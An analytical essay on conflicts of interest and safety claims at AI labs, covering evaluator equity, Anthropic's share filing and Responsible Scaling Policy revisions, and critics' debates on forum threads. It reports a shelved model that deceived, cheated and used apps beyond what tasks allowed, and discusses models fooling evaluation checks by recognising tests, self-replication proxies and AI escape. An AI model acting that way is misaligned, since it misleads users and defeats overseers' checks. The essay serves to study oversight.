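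The employee may well be right that evaluators' friendships influence them more than their pay does, but a lab can change their pay more easily, by rewriting their contracts. Replying to a similar comment, Scholl explains why honesty may not be enough. People are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake or that a particular action would help, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

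Employees who pledge their equity to charity can still have a conflict of interest. The same thread says Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, so each dollar of shares they pledge would provide four dollars for charity. Someone who cares a lot about charity could be more reluctant to risk those donations than their own money.

### What Anthropic's share filing shows

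Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, which made its leaders' stakes visible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares. The $14 billion figure is based on the price investors paid in the spring, and Wall Street estimates for the public sale would roughly double it. The co-founders include the chief executive; Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside the models; and Sam McCandlish, who in 2024 received staff reports about breaches of the company's safety policy, and whose stake is worth $13.7 billion. All seven have promised to give away most of their wealth.

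At these prices, the proposal looks much harder to apply to leaders than to red-teamers. If a safety decision cut Anthropic's value by 10%, an evaluator who had accumulated four years of equity at $600,000 a year would lose $240,000, while a co-founder would lose about $1.4 billion. Paying the evaluator in cash is cheap, but buying out all seven founders would cost about $100 billion, or three-quarters of the cash that Mowshowitz counts. Realistically, founders could only end their conflict of interest by selling to other investors or giving their shares away. The sums may exaggerate the difference in temptation, though, because losing $1.4 billion wouldn't change how a founder lives, while losing $240,000 might stop an evaluator from buying a house.

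Scholl had already raised the problem of founders' equity with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky had announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was moving to a think tank. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was trying to convert the equity into cash. Karnofsky answered that the decision was his wife's, that her shares had important voting rights, and that selling them would make little difference because he would still be married to the president.

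Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) weakens the argument about voting rights. According to the filing, a company owned by the co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. That share carries no right to profits, so the founders' control will no longer come mainly from the stock that makes them rich. Karnofsky's point about marriage still stands and applies more widely, because a founder who sold all their stock would still have a reputation, colleagues and perhaps a spouse tied to the company's success.

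Anthropic has also accepted something like Scholl's principle for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board and is meant to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees. If financial independence matters in the people who choose the directors, it is hard to see why it would matter less in those who judge whether a model is dangerous. By Mowshowitz's reading, though, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and most of them presumably own equity.

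A public listing should make the proposal easier to carry out. One Anthropic employee in the Carlsmith thread had not yet had a chance to sell shares. Once its stock trades daily, a lab could have evaluators sell their shares as soon as they vest, much as Beth Barnes sold her OpenAI equity. Unvested shares would still expose them to the stock price.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like evidence against Scholl. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had planned the release for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.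 Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed what a task allowed.

The decision shows that a lab whose staff own equity can cancel a model over safety, but this is compatible with Scholl's argument. A biased evaluator can still recognise a glaring problem, and the bias he describes would mainly affect judgments of unclear results. Suppose an unbiased lab would shelve a model with results this bad 95% of the time, and a biased one 80% of the time. An observer who initially thought OpenAI equally likely to be biased or unbiased should then raise the chance that it is unbiased only from 50% to 54%.

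The financial sacrifice was also probably modest. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before. It therefore had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or uses their apps without permission, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may even have protected the company's value. Stopping development of more capable models for a year would be a much harder test, because safety would then clearly conflict with the share price.

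Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Paying evaluators in cash can't remove executives' conflict of interest. An outside regulator with the power to block a release would avoid that conflict, but it would still depend on the lab's own staff for much of its evidence, so their pay would also matter.

Outsiders could learn more from a lab's borderline results than from one cancelled model. If the lab set its thresholds in advance and published the results for every model, released or shelved, they could check how often it released a model when the results were borderline. The lab could also state how it pays the people who ran the tests.

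## Why Scholl doubts Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic has published thresholds of a sort since 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably from 2023, Scholl quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that such a plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this to mean that Amodei liked these policies partly because they hardly constrain companies from building more powerful models. That reading is harsh, since any sensible rule doesn't restrict harmless work. But a rule like this depends on the company's ability to tell when slowing down is necessary, and Scholl's main argument is that Anthropic can't tell.

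### The "vibe checks" argument

In the summer of 2024, LessWrong users were discussing why Anthropic's staff so rarely explain its safety plans in public. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, blamed confidentiality and the hostility of many replies. He found these discussions exhausting and said that people treated any slip of memory as a lie. Scholl suggested that the problem was the plan itself. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to build a mind vastly smarter than any human and, as he understood it, planned to make this go well basically by "doing periodic vibe checks", slang for judging something by the general impression it gives.

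When others objected, Scholl replied that Anthropic looks for threats mostly by red-teaming. Nobody understands the models well enough to check for the truly worrying properties, so red-teamers look for distant proxies, or for abilities that might come first. For example, they might test whether a model can search a filesystem for passwords, because it may need to do that before it can self-replicate (copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help). Scholl argued that such tests mostly measure how "broadly sketchy-seeming" evaluators find the model. He also thought the RSP described the company's response with so many caveats and "weasel words" that it barely constrained what Anthropic would do. Staff would therefore be relying on impressions to decide both whether a model was dangerous and what to do about it.

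If searching for passwords really is a prerequisite for replication, a model that fails the password test can't replicate, so failure is stronger evidence of safety than Scholl allows. But a model might get access by tricking an engineer instead, and red-teamers might not find the prompt that brings out an ability the model has. Passing the test is weak evidence of danger, because replication takes many other skills too. Proxy tests are therefore most useful while models still fail them, because once models pass, the company loses its evidence of safety without gaining much evidence of danger.

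Scholl granted that Anthropic's process was more involved than an ordinary vibe check, but expected its conclusions to be only about as sound. That goes too far, because two teams can run the same password test and compare results, and an outsider can dispute their interpretation. His point about the response is stronger, because a repeatable test doesn't help much if the company can decide afterwards what the result means.

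### The replies

Joseph Miller called the remark an "obvious straw-man" that made the argument easy to dismiss, though he thought the underlying point was basically correct. Another commenter denied that it was a straw man and imagined people piling up uranium next to a city. These people have detectors, which they check in private, and are hiring someone to write safety documents, but they can't explain what a safe pile of that size would look like.

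Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, thought the remark had some truth but psychologised Anthropic's staff and summarised the company unfairly. Scholl conceded that it was probably "unnecessarily rude/a mistake" to reduce the whole RSP to a sentence when the two sides disagreed so much to begin with, but he still considered the sentence fair. A further reply, preserved on Scholl's comment page, pointed out a gap in his argument, since even a poor plan wouldn't explain why Anthropic's staff found public discussion difficult. Hatfield-Dodds had given his own reasons, and Scholl offered no evidence that they weren't the real ones.

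Zach Stein-Perlman, whose post had started the discussion, accepted that Anthropic had no "real plan" in the critics' sense but didn't think this mattered much. He argued that if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, someone less careful would, so it made no sense to judge the company in isolation. An opponent wasn't convinced that Anthropic had done more good than harm even by that standard, because it was advancing the AI frontier and lobbying against regulation. Another commenter said the company would be more believable if it publicly admitted that no one, itself included, had a credible plan, and called for the whole industry to stop.

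In a separate thread in early 2025, someone told Anthropic's critics to produce a model with numbers or admit that they were confused. Scholl answered that some ethical considerations are hard to quantify. He suggested imagining how people would react if they learned what you had done, and guessed that they would riot worldwide if they understood that a company was creating minds with a double-digit percentage chance of killing everyone. Readers pointed out that nuclear weapons had also posed some risk of extinction without causing such riots, and that technology leaders had already announced the risks of AI openly. Both replies count against his prediction, though the absence of riots doesn't necessarily mean that people have agreed to the risk.

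Stein-Perlman's argument is mainly about whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Anthropic could be the most careful of the frontier labs and still be wrong when it calls a model safe. An outsider deciding whether to believe that claim needs to look at the evidence behind it, and comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google DeepMind helps little.

### "Responsible" companies and their regulators

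Scholl's dislike of relative standards also explains his objection to some of the field's vocabulary. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread the safety researcher Buck has kept since 2019, Buck distinguished several levels of caution. At the strictest level, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use. Buck thought competition would probably prevent developers from being this cautious, and expected even "relatively reasonable" ones to work in a huge rush. In a summer 2024 reply, Scholl objected to "reasonable", and to Anthropic's use of "responsible", because a strategy can be "marginally less disastrous" than the alternatives without being reasonable in any absolute sense.

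Buck replied that a developer who minimises total risk in a bad situation is acting reasonably, even if earlier mistakes created the situation. Scholl agreed, but he wanted developers in that position to admit the situation was bad, so that others would not assume they had it under control. He thought AI companies had strong incentives not to admit this. Buck called this "very fair" and thought it very likely that the companies would keep misleading people about the absolute level of risk.

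By absolute standards, Scholl means something like the standards of ordinary engineering. In another 2024 exchange, he complained that estimates of AI risk were mostly verbal guesses at some double-digit chance of extinction, whereas society expects an engineering project to have a predictable and tolerable risk. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought a developer could probably make a case that very powerful but not unlimited systems posed a risk of 1–5%. The case would combine experiments on misaligned models, monitoring, and checks that a model does most of its reasoning in readable text. Greenblatt too called that level of risk "horrifying", so the two mostly disagreed about what current methods could establish.

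In early 2025 someone questioned why critics focused so intensely on particular people and companies. Scholl hadn't noticed much intensity, but he gave a practical reason for some scrutiny. The more "responsible" and earnest AI companies seem, the more governments may regulate them like technology startups rather than like "private citizens building WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction), so information about how hard the companies are really trying could affect the law. This is a plausible guess about regulators, but he cited no example.

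Scholl doubts, however, that RSP-style regulation would help. Still, when Hatfield-Dodds argued against fixing detailed rules too early, Scholl asked when the right time would be, since Amodei expected models that need much stronger safeguards to arrive between 2025 and 2028. Hatfield-Dodds said he had publicly supported SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and that he tended to favour general frameworks and liability over laws that specify exact tests. Scholl's own argument supports that preference, because a law that required today's password test would turn a doubtful proxy into an official standard.

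### Amodei's sincerity

If Anthropic's decisions depend on judgement, it matters whose judgement it is. In March 2025, Raemon argued in *Anthropic, and taking technical philosophy more seriously* that aligning very capable AI might take many years of difficult conceptual work, and that Anthropic's leaders weren't preparing for this. But he still believed they were "at least reasonably earnestly trying to do good things within their worldview". Scholl replied that this is probably true of most people, including most who have done great harm, because people can form a worldview afterwards to justify what they already wanted to do.

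One can sometimes tell the difference by checking whether a worldview is coherent. Scholl thought this was impossible with Amodei's views on alignment, because he could find nothing Amodei had written about it except *Concrete Problems*, an early research paper. Scholl said that in interviews Amodei always changed the subject to misuse (people using AI to do harm), which he seemed to have really thought about. Scholl thought it unlikely that Amodei had a coherent view of alignment and had just neglected to mention it, and he invited counterexamples.

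Raemon thought it more likely that Amodei was truly worried about misuse and didn't believe alignment was very hard. Scholl accepted the part about misuse but wouldn't call Amodei's view of alignment a belief, since he expected Amodei to have mentioned any actual arguments for it by then. Another commenter, without claiming inside knowledge, guessed that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan put the risk of misalignment about five times lower than the commenter did, and the risk from totalitarian governments about twice as high. Those estimates would explain most of what Anthropic does without assuming insincerity.

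The lack of published arguments from Amodei is better evidence that outsiders can't check his reasoning than that he has none. Executives keep many of their views private, and Raemon noted that Anthropic does treat it as a serious possibility, in its statement of core views, that alignment is very hard. But if a company asks the public to rely on its leaders' judgement, the public can reasonably expect to see some of their reasoning about the company's central problem.

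### How much could the planned work achieve?

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, did publish a strategy in a spring 2025 essay on the company's alignment blog. He compared it to the bumpers in a bowling lane, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Anthropic would build many "largely-independent" ways of noticing that a model was misaligned, including red-teaming, audits of the model's internal workings, and monitoring soon after release, and would then correct any misalignment it found. He believed this work could "almost entirely" remove the risk of unwittingly putting misaligned agents with roughly the ability of human experts in positions where they could do severe harm, even without further breakthroughs.

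Scholl said the essay had helped him understand Anthropic's strategy. But he found little argument that the strategy would work, and called the claim "wildly overconfident" given the evidence. He also thought it would be hard for Anthropic to change course adequately if it needed to.

A lot depends on the word "independent". Suppose there are three checks and each misses 20% of misaligned models. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss only

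0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

But if one misaligned model in ten can fool all three checks, perhaps because it recognises tests, then at least 10% will pass. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness wouldn't help. To justify "almost entirely", Anthropic would need evidence that its checks don't share weaknesses, which is hard to get without examples of the models that fool them.

Scholl's prior beliefs make him harder to satisfy. In November 2024, while discussing whether training AI models to kill people would make them more dangerous, he estimated about a 15% chance that alignment is easy enough that existing kinds of technique could suffice. His estimate that they will suffice must be lower. He has also doubted that studying models at the level of machine learning will reveal whether they are "trying to screw us", noting that learning about neural coding hadn't helped him predict his girlfriend.

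The estimate doesn't strictly contradict Bowman, who wrote only about agents near human level and about catching misalignment, while Scholl was considering alignment in general. Still, someone who thinks current techniques will probably fail will want much more evidence to believe that a few of them together nearly eliminate a risk. Scholl didn't explain how he reached 15%, and a reader who starts with an estimate of 60% could find the same essay fairly persuasive.

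A commenter in the *technical philosophy* thread gave a reason for starting higher. If researchers could reliably reproduce misalignment in experiments, they could test different sets of countermeasures, and the commenter doubted they would need more than 32 attempts to find one that worked. The commenter thought the central difficulty was detecting misalignment consistently and making sure a countermeasure hadn't just replaced a visible kind with a hidden one. So this more optimistic view also depends on measurement, where Scholl thinks Anthropic is weakest.

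### The 2026 revision of the RSP

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, which moved away from firm commitments. It introduced a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and took steps towards outside review. The employee who led the revision explained the change by saying that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach abilities that, under the old policy, implied a need for protection against state-backed hackers. The employee saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The employee also thought that competitors wouldn't follow and that the public would probably treat a pause as a false alarm.

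The policy had always allowed for revision. Under an earlier version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. But the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for many people's impression that it had bound itself to stop.

This supports Scholl's view that the RSP did little to constrain the company. Anthropic loosened the commitments before they forced it to do anything as drastic as pausing, and even if every reason it gave was sound, outsiders learned that they couldn't rely on such commitments. The employee also felt that the old rules had put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. That is plausible, because anyone who found that a model had crossed the next threshold would have triggered a requirement the company couldn't meet.

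Scholl's doubts about measurement also hold up well. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much further work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Once a company's models start to pass proxy tests, the tests can't establish whether the risk is low or high.

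But Anthropic didn't wait for proof before it acted. The stronger safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Many departments had to cooperate, and customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless work. The employee believes this wouldn't have happened without something very like the RSP, which is evidence against Scholl's claim that the policy barely constrained the response. The employee helped develop the idea of such policies and so is hardly neutral, but also admitted doubting whether the result had been worth the effort.

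In the *technical philosophy* thread, a commenter other than Scholl had doubted that Anthropic would pause for long unless the evidence was so overwhelming that its competitors had to stop too. The employee's explanation supports much of that doubt. The employee wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that it did no good for responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on. The employee could imagine a future in which stopping alone was the best way to raise the alarm, but didn't think Anthropic should commit to that in advance. These were the employee's own views, and the company's leaders might decide otherwise.
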